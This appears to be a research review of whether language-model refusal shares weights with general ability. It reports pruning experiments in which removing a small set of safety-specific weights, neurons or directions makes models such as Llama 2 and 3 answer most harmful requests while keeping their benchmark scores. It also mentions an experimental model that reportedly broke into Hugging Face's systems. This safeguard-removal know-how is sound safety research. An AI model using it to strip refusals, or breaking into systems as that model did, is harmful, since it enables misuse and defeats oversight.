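# Do refusal and general ability in language models share the same weights, and what follows for removing safety training?

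## What does it mean to ask which weights a model uses to refuse?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment (a "token"), adds one of them to the text, and repeats. The computation uses billions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters, whose values come from training. Developers of most chat models also train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Researchers have tried to find out which weights produce refusals, and whether the same weights also produce the model's grammar, knowledge and reasoning. The question matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. Someone who found and disabled the refusal weights in such a model might end up with a fully capable model that no longer refuses.

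### Weights, layers and activations

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of simple processing units, or neurons, joined by connections of differing strength. A weight is the strength of one connection. Training runs examples through the network, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Nobody writes a rule for adding numbers or for refusing to help a burglar. Everything the network can do comes from the values its weights reached in training. A fairly small model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion weights.

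Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the input into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. For example, at the last word of "how do I commit fraud?" it can bring in information from "how" and "commit". The second block, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, adds that MLP blocks often retrieve facts.

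Neither block overwrites the vectors it receives. Each adds its output to them, so that the vectors h after layer ℓ are

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) stands for the vectors once the attention block has made its addition. After the last layer, one more set of weights turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

Activations, the numbers that travel through the layers, change with every request, but the same eight billion weights process a question about fraud and a question about pancakes. Each block stores its weights in matrices and multiplies the incoming activations by them. In an attention block, the matrices determine which positions exchange information and what passes between them. The classic MLP block has two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. The weights to which a study attributes refusal are particular entries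 in these matrices.

Every weight in a standard transformer takes part in every answer, so the weights a model uses to refuse have to be the ones that make a difference to whether it refuses. Researchers can test this by changing weights and checking whether the model still refuses and whether it still does arithmetic. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) state in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that such experiments show that weights are necessary for a behaviour, not that they are sufficient. A behaviour that needs a small set of weights may also need many others. When all weights except the ones they identified are set to zero, the model collapses.

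Finding one internal structure that controls refusal does not show that it is the only one. Barez and colleagues make this point about the refusal direction, a direction in the activations along which refused and answered requests differ. A model may represent refusal in a more complicated way, across many layers. The weights alone also do not determine how often a model refuses. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba with a switch that makes the model write out its reasoning before it answers. In the version with 1.7 billion weights, turning the switch on left the weights unchanged but raised the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe final answer from 31.7% to 40.8%.

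### How refusal gets into the weights

A model acquires most of its language and knowledge in pre-training, when it learns over weeks or months to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. This produces a base model, and deliberate training to refuse generally comes later, in post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a typical order of supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning.

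In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests with the responses they want, and adjust the weights to make those responses more probable. For a harmful request, the wanted response is a refusal. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better and one worse, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes one way to make such pairs. The model answers each harmful request several times, and if the answers include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the two are paired with the refusal as the better one.

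In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of learning from examples. A scoring system assigns each answer a reward, and training shifts the weights towards answers that scored well. The reward that Latif and colleagues used in their own safety training gives full marks for refusing a harmful request and nothing for refusing a harmless one, so a model that refused everything would score badly. Such training rewards the model for distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, not just for refusing.

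The same team measured what the successive stages did to Olmo 3, whose developers published its intermediate versions. The team gave the model with seven billion weights harmful requests from two public test sets, and an automated judge labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

| Version of Olmo 3 (Instruct branch) | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
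| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Final, after preference tuning and reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the change. Preference tuning then made the model slightly less safe, and reinforcement learning did not fully reverse that. The base model's figure needs careful reading because the judge counted an answer as unsafe only if it gave real assistance, so off-topic rambling counted as safe even though the model had not refused. Later training does not automatically teach a model to refuse. One variant of Olmo 3, trained directly from the base model using reinforcement learning on a general objective, gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests, more than the base model did.

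Safety examples can be a small part of post-training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists the contents of the Olmo 3 post-training data, which has about 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 preference pairs. Most of these cover chat, mathematics, precise instruction following and similar tasks. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, supplies 10,957 of the fine-tuning examples, or about 0.5%.

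These procedures don't assign refusal to particular weights. Ordinary fine-tuning computes an adjustment for every weight in the network, so a refusal example can change any of them. We therefore have to find out by experiment which weights a model uses to refuse, and one could reasonably guess that they are separate from the weights behind its general ability or shared with them. A model learns to refuse late in training, from comparatively few examples, when it can already write and reason, which suggests that refusal is a thin addition that might be removable. However, Barez and colleagues report that single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. One explanation, which they still treat as a hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts have to share them. If refusal is represented in the same way, the weights behind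 it probably have other functions too.

### Five abilities and one request

So far "refusal" has meant a single behaviour, but the experiments compare at least five. Distinguishing them makes much of the apparent disagreement in this field easier to follow.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, give the example of a request for the key steps to commit a fraud. They argue that to respond well, a model must first understand that the request asks for a set of steps, then recognise that fraud is illegal and the intent harmful, and finally compose a reply that declines. Only part of this is specific to safety. The rest is ordinary language ability, which the model also needs for "how do I report a fraud?", a similarly worded question that deserves a full answer. A model that cannot tell the two requests apart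 cannot reliably refuse only the harmful one.

Refusing is a language task, so refusal and general ability necessarily share some weights. Wei and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest set of weights that contribute only to safety, rather than every weight that refusal needs.

General ability is one of the five. The other four all concern harm, and Orgad and colleagues test each of them separately, mostly by changing what they put in front of the same harmful request. Applied to the fraud question, the whole scheme looks like this:

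| Ability | What the model receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | "How do I commit fraud?" | It declines |
| Detecting harm | The same request, with the question whether it is harmful, yes or no | "Yes" here, and "no" for a harmless counterpart |
| Explaining harm | The same request, with an instruction to analyse why it is harmful | An accurate and clear account of the risks, which a second model grades from 1 to 5 |
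| Producing a harmful answer | The plain request, once refusal is out of the way | Specific, usable help with the fraud, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| General ability (utility) | Tasks unrelated to harm: trivia, school mathematics, programming, following instructions | Correct answers on standard benchmarks |

A model can stop refusing without producing harmful answers. If damage to its weights leaves it writing gibberish, it no longer refuses, but its output doesn't help anyone commit fraud. Whether a study detects this depends on its test, so a loss of "safety" can mean rather different things in two studies. Wei and colleagues counted an attack on the model as successful when the response lacked the stock phrases of a refusal, so gibberish counted as a success. Orgad and colleagues scored harmful answers with a classifier that also measures whether the content is specific and relevant to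 the request, and gibberish scores close to zero on it.

Detection scores can mislead in a similar way, because a model that answers "yes, harmful" to everything will catch every harmful request. Orgad and colleagues therefore average the rate of "yes" on harmful requests with the rate of "no" on harmless ones, so a model that always says "yes" scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

Detecting harm and refusing are also separable in principle. A model could label the fraud request as harmful and then answer it anyway, or refuse it while explaining very badly what is wrong with fraud. Whether real models separate these abilities internally is a question about their weights, and the answer for one pair of abilities may not hold for another. For example, refusing might depend heavily on general ability while producing harmful answers does not, or the reverse.

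### Why the answer matters for open-weight models

A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse, and fix a weakness for all users at once. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with few, if any, of these protections. The effects of training, including training to refuse, are stored in the model's weights, which the new owner can edit.

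Bengio and colleagues conclude that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and that released weights cannot be recalled. They also note that open weights let researchers study models and let people who could never afford to train a large model adapt one to their own language or trade. Many users, they write, will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, so their concern is the few who are highly motivated. They estimate that, as of February 2026, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, so capabilities that safeguards now block in closed models may soon be available in models that anyone can download.

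Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July that were labelled as having no safeguards. Some of the demand for models that refuse less is legitimate. Hall recounts that when an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because the American commercial models it tried first had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

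The location of refusal looks like a security question. If refusal depends on a small set of weights that do little else, someone who has the model may be able to disable those weights and keep everything else. Wei and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why safety training has been so easy to undo. If refusal depends on weights that general ability also needs, removing it might damage the model and make it less useful for fraud or anything else. Wei and colleagues propose making the weights critical to safety hard to isolate, as a possible way to build safer models.

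The second inference, that sharing weights protects refusal from removal, is a hypothesis. Experiments on overlap typically test what happens when a weight is set to zero, and the amount of overlap they find depends partly on how they measure it. But someone trying to remove refusal does not have to set any weight to zero. If a weight has the value 0.8, and both refusal and arithmetic fail when it is set to zero, the two behaviours share that weight by any ordinary measure. Yet lowering it to 0.7 might disrupt refusal without affecting arithmetic, and further training makes many such small changes at once. Sharing would protect refusal only if every practicable way of removing it also seriously harmed the model's general ability, and a count of shared weights cannot establish that.

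## How is overlap between two abilities measured?

One way to look for shared weights is to rank every weight in a model by its importance to each of two abilities and count how many rank near the top of both lists. Another is pruning, which means setting the weights behind one ability to zero and checking whether the other ability gets worse. The counts are easier to obtain but also easier to misread, and several disagreements in this field come from interpreting them without the pruning results.

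### Scoring a single weight

The most direct way to test what a weight does would be to set it to zero, run the model on some examples and record what changes. A model with eight billion weights would require eight billion experiments, so researchers estimate the results instead. Wei et al. and Orgad et al. both do this with the SNIP score, which comes from earlier work on shrinking neural networks.

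The calculation starts with an example of the ability, such as a question about committing fraud followed by a refusal. The model gives this response some probability p, and the loss is

L = −log p(response | prompt).

The lower the loss, the more likely the model is to give that response. The gradient ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to a weight w, or how fast the loss changes as w increases slightly. Pruning moves the weight from w to 0. If the slope stayed the same all the way, the loss would change by

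L(0) − L(w) ≈ −w · ∂L/∂w.

The SNIP score of a weight w is w · ∂L/∂w, the weight times the gradient of the loss L. For example, a weight of 0.8 with a gradient of −0.05 has a score of −0.04, so pruning it should raise the loss by about 0.04 and make the refusal slightly less likely. One forward and backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every weight, and therefore every score.

This first-order estimate uses only the slope at the weight's current value. Zero may be far from that value, and the slope may change in between. Each score also estimates the effect of removing one weight while keeping all the others. If two weights can each compensate for the loss of the other, both can have low scores even though pruning them together would do a lot of damage.

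Studies differ in whether they keep the sign of the score. Wei and colleagues average the absolute values across examples, so a weight ranks highly if pruning it would change the loss a lot in either direction. Orgad and colleagues keep the sign when they choose weights to prune, so a negative score marks a weight that supports the response and a positive score marks one that works against it. A weight that scores −0.04 on one example and +0.04 on another averages 0.04 by the absolute method and zero by the signed method.

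Orgad and colleagues use absolute scores for the general abilities they want to preserve. They reason that a weight with a large influence is worth protecting whether that influence is positive or negative, and that the sign is more sensitive to noise. This combination gave them the best results, but their lists of weights for harmful answers and for general ability therefore come from slightly different measurements.

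Wei and colleagues also use Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of the activations that reach it. This score estimates how much removing the weight would change the layer's output, rather than the loss.

### Counting shared weights

To turn scores into a measure of overlap, researchers pick a cut-off, such as the top 5%, and keep the weights above it for each ability. This gives two sets, A and B. The Jaccard index is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

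J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

It is 0 if the sets have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical.

In a model with one million weights, the top 5% for refusal and the top 5% for general ability contain 50,000 weights each. If the two sets were unrelated, 5% of the refusal weights would fall in the other set by chance. That is 2,500 shared weights out of 97,500 in either set, an index of about 0.026. If the sets share 20,000 weights, there are 80,000 in either set and the index is 0.25. In that case, 40% of the refusal weights are also among the top weights for general ability, eight times as many as expected by chance.

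The chance level depends on the cut-off. If each set contains a fraction f of all weights, the index expected by chance is approximately f / (2 − f), which is close to zero for very small sets. The table uses an index of 0.03 in a model with eight billion weights as an example.

| Share of weights in each set | Weights in each set | Shared by chance | Index by chance | Shared if the index is 0.03 |
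|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 million | 20 million | 0.026 | 23 million |
| 1% | 80 million | 800,000 | 0.005 | 4.7 million |
| 4 in 100,000 | 320,000 | 13 | 0.00002 | 18,600 |

An index of 0.03 is barely above chance when each set contains 5% of the weights, but more than a thousand times the chance level when each contains four weights in 100,000. Even then, each set shares only about 6% of its members with the other.

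Orgad and colleagues compared the sets of weights behind refusing, detecting, explaining and producing harm. They describe the sets as largely disjoint, which is fair because every pair had an overlap index below 0.033. The sets could still be related, because they are so small that an index near 0.033 would be far above chance.

An index above chance does not prove a special connection either. Some weights probably matter for almost anything a model writes, and they would appear on both lists even if the two abilities had nothing else in common. Comparing both abilities with a third helps. Orgad and colleagues found that the weights for two types of harmful answer overlapped more with each other than with the weights for answering trivia questions.

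### Subtracting the weights for general ability

To isolate the weights that contribute only to safety, Wei and colleagues take a set difference. They start with the top q% of weights for safety and remove any that are also in the top p% for utility:

S(p, q) = S_safety(q) − S_utility(p).

In the example with one million weights, subtracting the 20,000 shared weights from the 50,000 refusal weights leaves 30,000. Orgad and colleagues use the same subtraction to isolate weights for harmful answers.

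The 30,000 remaining weights have no overlap with the utility set only because the subtraction removed every shared weight. If refusal and general ability had shared 49,900 of their 50,000 weights, the subtraction would have left 100, also with no overlap. A Jaccard index of zero between the remaining weights and the utility set is therefore not evidence that the abilities are separate. The remaining weights may still matter to general ability, since the subtraction keeps a weight that ranks just below the utility cut-off. To find out whether general ability needs these weights, researchers have to prune them and test the model.

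Subtraction also affects comparisons between other abilities. Orgad and colleagues report indices below 0.033, but these are for the sets they pruned, which already excluded weights important for harmless tasks. Refusing and explaining harm may both rely on many of the excluded weights, so the low indices show only that little overlap is left after the subtraction.

### Comparing directions instead of single weights

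An ability may depend on a pattern spread across a whole matrix, with no single weight standing out, so some researchers compare subspaces instead. A direction is a combination of the numbers in a vector, and a subspace contains every combination of a few chosen directions. For example, the floor of a room is a two-dimensional subspace of three-dimensional space.

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in algebra, splits a matrix into directions and ranks them by how much of the matrix they account for. Wei and colleagues apply it to the outputs of each layer, once for refusals and once for ordinary answers, and compare the top 100 directions from each. Their measure is

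φ = ‖U_uᵀ U_s‖² / min(k_u, k_s),

where the columns of U_u and U_s are the utility and safety directions, and k_u and k_s are the numbers of directions. The product U_uᵀ U_s is a table of cosines between every utility direction and every safety direction. A cosine is 1 or −1 for two directions along the same line and 0 for two directions at right angles. The double bars with the square mean that all the cosines are squared and added up. The result is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles in every respect and 1 if the smaller one lies entirely inside the larger one.

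Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, apply almost the same formula to weight updates, which are the differences between a model's weights before and after a round of training. One update might come from training on mathematics and another from training on harmful answers. Their measure, Mode Subspace Overlap or MSO, takes four steps:

1. Split both updates into ranked directions.
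2. Choose a fraction η, say 80%, and keep the smallest number of top directions that account for that fraction of each update's squared size. This leaves k_V directions for one update and k_W for the other.
3. Compute all the cosines between the two groups of directions.
4. Add up their squares and divide by the smaller of k_V and k_W.

Two random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k_V, k_W) / d, and a measured overlap is meaningful only relative to this chance level. For example, a wall and the floor of a room are at right angles but share the line where they meet, so their overlap is 0.5. This is less than the 2/3 expected for two random planes in three dimensions. With 100 directions each in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the chance level is only about 0.024. However, as η approaches 100%, the number of directions grows and the chance level can approach 1,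 so a high overlap at a high η may mean very little.

All the pairs of updates that Ponkshe and colleagues compared overlapped more than expected by chance, so their argument depends on which pairs overlapped most. These comparisons need care because the updates may need different numbers of directions to reach the same η, so the chance level can differ between pairs. The measure also ignores sign, so two updates with high overlap may push the model in opposite directions. For example, training that makes a model safer and training that exactly undoes it would have an MSO of 1, because reversing an update leaves its subspace unchanged.

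### Pruning for one ability and testing the others

In the behavioural test, researchers prune the weights they identified for one ability and measure the others before and after. A single result can mislead because one ability may just be more fragile than the other. Suppose that refusal and arithmetic used exactly the same weights, but refusal failed after damage to 5% of them and arithmetic only after damage to 20%. Pruning 10% would stop the refusals and spare the arithmetic, so the two would look separate. Researchers can check for this by also pruning the weights identified for arithmetic. If that disables arithmetic but spares refusal, fragility can't explain both results. Neuropsychologists, who draw similar inferences from patients with brain injuries, call this a double dissociation. Orgad and colleagues report one between the ability to refuse and the ability to produce harmful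 answers.

Researchers also vary how many weights they prune, and plot the loss of the targeted ability against the loss of general ability. If the two abilities decline in proportion, they are entangled at every level of pruning tested. If the targeted ability declines sharply while general ability barely changes, the two are separable. Testing several levels is more informative than testing only one, which the researchers might have chosen because it happened to work well.

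As a check on their method, Orgad and colleagues pruned weights for factual knowledge, using trivia questions. The model's ability to produce harmful answers fell roughly in step with its knowledge, which means the method does not cleanly separate every ability from the others. Pruning for harmful answers, however, largely spares factual knowledge, so the separation between the two runs in only one direction. One would expect this if producing a harmful answer takes general knowledge plus something more specific.

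### Necessary and sufficient weights

Pruning can show that weights are necessary for a behaviour, but not that they are sufficient for it. It can also miss weights that contribute. If either of two groups of weights can produce a refusal, the model will still refuse when only one group is pruned.

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) confusingly describe the result of a similar experiment as sufficiency. They zeroed whole rows of weight matrices to make models refuse more, and call the rows sufficient because zeroing them was enough to produce refusals. They explicitly do not claim that these rows are the only ones that would work, or that they contain the mechanism of refusal.

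Their results support this caution. They chose the rows with two attribution methods, which trace a model's output back to the parts of the network that produced it. The two methods' top 1% of rows had a Jaccard index of only 0.03 to 0.06, compared with about 0.005 for random rows. Yet zeroing either set made the models refuse more. Two sets of weights with little overlap can evidently affect the same behaviour, so a low Jaccard index does not show that two sets serve different behaviours.

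Orgad and colleagues identified refusal weights in Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. The two sets had broadly similar effects on behaviour but an overlap of 0.02%. One method selected about 2,600 times as many weights as the other, so even if the larger set had contained every weight in the smaller one, the Jaccard index would have been about 0.04%. If the reported overlap is a Jaccard index, roughly half of the smaller set was inside the larger one.

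Orgad and colleagues found that pruning the top-ranked weights for one harm-related ability could impair another, even though the two sets of weights barely overlapped. They suggest that weights ranked as important for explaining harm may also contribute to refusal without being among the top-ranked weights for refusal.

### Controls

Setting weights to zero puts a network into a state that training never produced. The model may perform badly because of this general disruption rather than the loss of those particular weights. To rule this out, researchers also set other weights to zero and compare the results.

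The simplest control is to prune the same number of randomly chosen weights. Orgad and colleagues used a stricter version that also matched the number of weights in every matrix and their approximate magnitudes. Pruning this random set had practically no effect on harmful answers or on general ability, so the choice of weights matters. But this test is fairly easy to pass, since most individual weights in a large model make little difference.

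In a second, stricter control, they left the top-ranked weights in place and pruned a similar number ranked just below them. This made harmful answers less harmful, but pruning the top-ranked weights consistently reduced the harm more. The ranking is therefore informative, but the cut-off isn't a natural boundary, because weights below it also contribute to the behaviour.

A score might also identify the right layers without identifying the right weights inside them. Eswar and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by zeroing random rows, with the same number in each layer as in their selected set. Zeroing the selected rows produced a refusal rate of 92.6% on requests about crime, compared with an average of 26.4% for the random rows, so the choice of rows within the layers mattered. For subspaces, Ponkshe and colleagues use comparable controls, replacing the top directions with randomly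 chosen ones or with directions from a random matrix.

### How the set-up changes the answer

Even with good controls, the weights that a study identifies depend on its examples. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this for four published methods of locating safety weights. They ran each method on ten sets of harmful requests and computed the Jaccard index across all ten results, which is the number of weights in every set divided by the number in at least one. They then subtracted the weights for general ability and computed it again. Three of the methods, one of them with two different scores, gave these results for Qwen2.5 7B:

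| What the method selects | Index across ten sets | After subtracting utility |
|---|---|---|
| Single weights, by SNIP score | 0.35–0.46 | 0.21–0.26 |
| Single weights, by Wanda score | 0.57–0.69 | 0.26–0.37 |
| Neurons (whole rows or columns of a matrix) | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Weights in small add-on matrices trained for safety | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The ranges come from different cut-offs. The fourth method selects whole layers, and Li and colleagues could not identify a unique set of safety layers with it. An index across ten sets is also stricter than an index for two, because adding a set can lower it but never raise it. These figures are not directly comparable with the pairwise indices above.

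Subtracting the same utility weights from all ten sets lowers the index only if they make up a larger share of the weights found every time than of the weights found at least once. The index fell, so the weights found with every set of examples are more likely than the rest to be ones that general ability also needs. The more specific weights vary with the examples. In one test with Llama 3 8B, nine of the ten sets of requests came from the same source. Adding the last of these nine reduced the index by 3.3%, but adding the set from a different source last reduced it by 23.7%.

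Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region. This does not make the scores useless, because a less stable ranking can be more accurate than a stable one. Eswar and colleagues ranked rows in Llama 3.1 8B by their average activation, and got almost the same ranking from 8 text samples as from 128. But when they zeroed the 30% of rows ranked least important, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose to about 140,000. When they chose the rows with a less stable attribution method, perplexity was 98. A claim to have located refusal therefore needs two tests: repeating the analysis on new examples to check that it selects the same weights, and pruning those weights to check that they affect refusal.

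Any claim that general ability survived depends on the tests used. Wei and colleagues average a model's accuracy on six multiple-choice tasks and treat a pruned model as reasonably capable if it scores above 0.5. The original Llama 2 7B chat model scored 0.58. Three of the tasks have two options and the others usually have four, so guessing would score about 0.375. A model that falls from 0.58 to 0.5 has therefore lost nearly 40% of its advantage over guessing.

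Broader tests can still miss damage close to the targeted ability. After Orgad and colleagues pruned Llama 3.1 8B to reduce its ability to give harmful answers, it kept most of its performance on many standard benchmarks. They then asked it harmless questions about financial advice, a subject where models learn to refuse harmful requests. The original model refused 2.3% of these harmless questions, and the pruned model refused 70.1%.

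## Are the weights behind refusal also the weights behind general ability?

Many of the weights behind refusal also support general ability. But experiments on a range of models have found a small set of weights that refusal depends on but that matter little for general ability. Zeroing this set stops most refusals, even though refusal needs many other weights too.

### A shared core and a small remainder

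The basic evidence comes from two pruning experiments by Wei and colleagues on Meta's 7- and 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat models. In one, they pruned the weights that ranked highest for refusal, whether or not general ability also needed them. The smaller model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six multiple-choice tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35, slightly below chance. Removing the most important of 4,096 directions, instead of individual weights, did similar damage, lowering accuracy to 0.38.

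Wei and colleagues think such a model stops refusing partly because it can no longer write grammatical text, and their test counts gibberish as a successful attack.

In the other experiment, they pruned only weights that ranked high for refusal but not for general ability, which made up less than 3% of the model. Afterwards, the model refused almost no harmful requests, and its accuracy stayed above 0.5. The number of pruned weights does not explain the difference in damage, because the more destructive set contained at most 1% of the model.

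A fall to 0.5 would still be a considerable loss. Removing directions separated refusal from general ability more clearly. Wei and colleagues removed refusal directions at right angles to the main directions for general ability, which made up less than 2.5% of all directions. In one case the model went from answering no plain harmful requests to answering 71% of them, and its accuracy was still 0.58. It answered more than 90% when the requests used either of two known tricks for getting round refusals.

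These results suggest that the model has a shared core of weights, which it needs for refusing and for everything else, and a small remainder that matters mainly for refusing. Pruning the weights ranked least important for refusal left accuracy largely stable, whereas pruning 10% of the weights at random pushed it below 0.5. Most of the weights that matter little for refusal therefore seem to matter little for general ability too. If the two abilities used different weights, the lowest-ranked weights would include many that general ability needs, and pruning them would have lowered accuracy.

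Wei and colleagues found that the weights behind refusal and general ability overlap less in the MLP blocks than in the attention blocks. They compared the top 5% of weights for each ability layer by layer, using the Jaccard index to measure overlap, and found the same pattern in the top 100 directions. This may be because MLP blocks hold more specialised knowledge, while attention blocks do work that almost any text requires.

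Looking for where the model represents harm is also not enough to find the refusal weights. An attention block consists of parallel units called heads, and more than half of the model's 1,024 heads contained enough information to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy. But pruning the most informative heads stopped fewer refusals than pruning the weights exclusive to refusal, for the same loss in the model's accuracy.

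Wei and colleagues worked only with Llama 2 chat because few openly available models had strong safety training at the time. Later teams have tested newer models and divided up the weights in other ways.

### Safety neurons

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, looked for "safety neurons", where a neuron is a whole row or column of a weight matrix. They estimated how much removing each neuron would change its layer's output, and kept the neurons with a large effect on every harmful request in their sample. These neurons contained less than 1% of the model's weights.

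Disabling these neurons did little damage to the model, even though this definition doesn't exclude neurons that matter just as much for harmless requests. By contrast, Wei and colleagues wrecked the model when they pruned the top of their refusal ranking. The general score below is the average of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Harmful requests answered: original | Safety neurons disabled | General score: original | Random neurons disabled | Safety neurons disabled |
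|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 4.2% | 87.2% | 36.5 | 35.6 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0% | 82.8% | 70.6 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.7% | 86.5% | 51.4 | 51.5 | 50.3 |

Disabling about 0.5% of the neurons lowered general ability scores by 1.1 to 3.0 points. In the two Llama models, disabling the same number of random neurons caused a loss more than half as large. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the neurons they found serve only safety.

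Another experiment in the same paper makes that hard to accept. The team ran their search on Wikipedia text to find "foundation neurons", which matter for language in general, and some of these were also safety neurons. They suspected that ordinary further training weakens refusal because it changes foundation neurons that refusal also depends on. So they gave models extra refusal training that changed only the safety neurons that were not also foundation neurons, and then trained the models on mathematics.

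Without the extra refusal training, mathematics training raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 answered from 0% to 41%. With the extra training beforehand, the share rose to 38% if that training used all the safety neurons, and to 26% if it used only those outside the overlap. For Mistral, which started at 36%, the three results were 79%, 72% and 41%. Using only the neurons outside the overlap therefore limited the rise but didn't prevent it. Zhao and colleagues say this is because too few safety neurons lie outside the overlap.

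They give no percentage for the overlap, but this explanation implies that it is substantial. Yet they disabled all the safety neurons with little loss of general ability, probably because the search picks out neurons that influence a layer's output, and a model can often compensate for losing such a neuron. So a neuron can be on both lists even if only refusal depends on it.

Other searches have found far smaller sets. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) covers ten models that process both images and text, and identifies between 48 and 130 safety neurons in each, about 0.01% of the total. Disabling them changed MMLU accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points in the seven models with complete results. But refusals fell by only 9% to 33%, and some of that drop may reflect different wording, since a model can decline a request without using its stock phrases. Some safety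 neurons therefore contribute little to general ability, but the sets most specific to safety may account for only part of refusal.

### Sorting a whole model into four groups

Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, tried to classify every unit in a model, including those unrelated to refusal. They hypothesize that a model capable of answering a harmful request already has the knowledge to do so, so safety training only has to teach it to choose between answering and refusing, and to produce a few standard refusals. If so, a small number of units should be enough to implement what safety training teaches.

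A unit in their study is a neuron inside an attention or MLP block, together with the weights that carry its activation onwards. Its importance is

I = Var(x) · ‖w‖²,

where x is the unit's activation, Var(x) is how much that activation varies across a set of examples, and ‖w‖² is the squared size of the outgoing weights. Li and Kim computed this once for safety examples and once for general tasks. They called a unit redundant if both scores were low, and assigned it to safety or utility if one score was much higher than the other. All remaining units went into a mixed group. They then pruned each of the smaller groups.

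| Units pruned | Llama 2 7B chat: share of units | Accuracy | Successful attacks | Llama 3 8B: share of units | Accuracy | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.3% | 18% | – | 61.2% | 29% |
| Safety | 1.3% | 56.9% | 84% | 1.4% | 57.6% | 93% |
| Utility | 13.3% | 42.7% | 48% | 6.8% | 44.4% | 24% |
| Redundant | 14.8% | 55.5% | 19% | 6.6% | 60.8% | 24% |
| Mixed | 70.6% | – | – | 85.2% | – | – |

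In Llama 3, pruning the safety units stopped most refusals and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while pruning the utility units lowered accuracy by nearly 17 points and made successful attacks slightly rarer. This is a double dissociation, so fragility alone can't explain why refusal fails first. The separation is less clear in Llama 2, where pruning the utility units also raised the attack success rate from 18% to 48%.

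The attack figures in the table are for models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's request. With a system prompt of a few sentences, pruning the safety units in Llama 2 raised the attack success rate only from 3% to 19%. The model still refused most of the time after losing every unit that Li and Kim classed as exclusive to safety, so other units must be able to support refusal. The same prompt helped much less in Llama 3, where the rate rose from 2% to 80%.

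Li and Kim identified the mixed group by elimination. They tried different amounts of pruning to set the sizes of the safety, utility and redundant groups, then classed all remaining units as mixed. That group could easily include units that matter somewhat more for mathematics than for refusal. In Llama 2, 70.6% of units were mixed, which shows that most units did not fit clearly into another group but does not show that both abilities need them.

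The classification also changes with training. Li and Kim trained Llama 2 chat further on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. Afterward, more than half of its safety units had moved to the mixed group, which grew to 78.6% of the model.

They also compared the chat model with its base model. Safety units made up 1.3% of the chat model, and 1.14 of those percentage points came from units that had served general ability in the base model (utility units). A random selection of units would have given almost the same result, because about 85% of all units in the base model counted as utility units, so the overlap does not show that safety training took over units from general ability. The comparison does suggest that safety training used little spare capacity, since most of the redundant units remained redundant.

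Li and Kim describe their hypothesis as only partly confirmed. They write that safety relies on the small group of units but is "not constructed by" it.

### Which layers carry refusal

If refusal has its own weights, they might be concentrated in one part of the network. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for that part using pairs of models with the same architecture, copying selected weights from a model with safety training into one without it. They tested the modified model on harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model originally answered.

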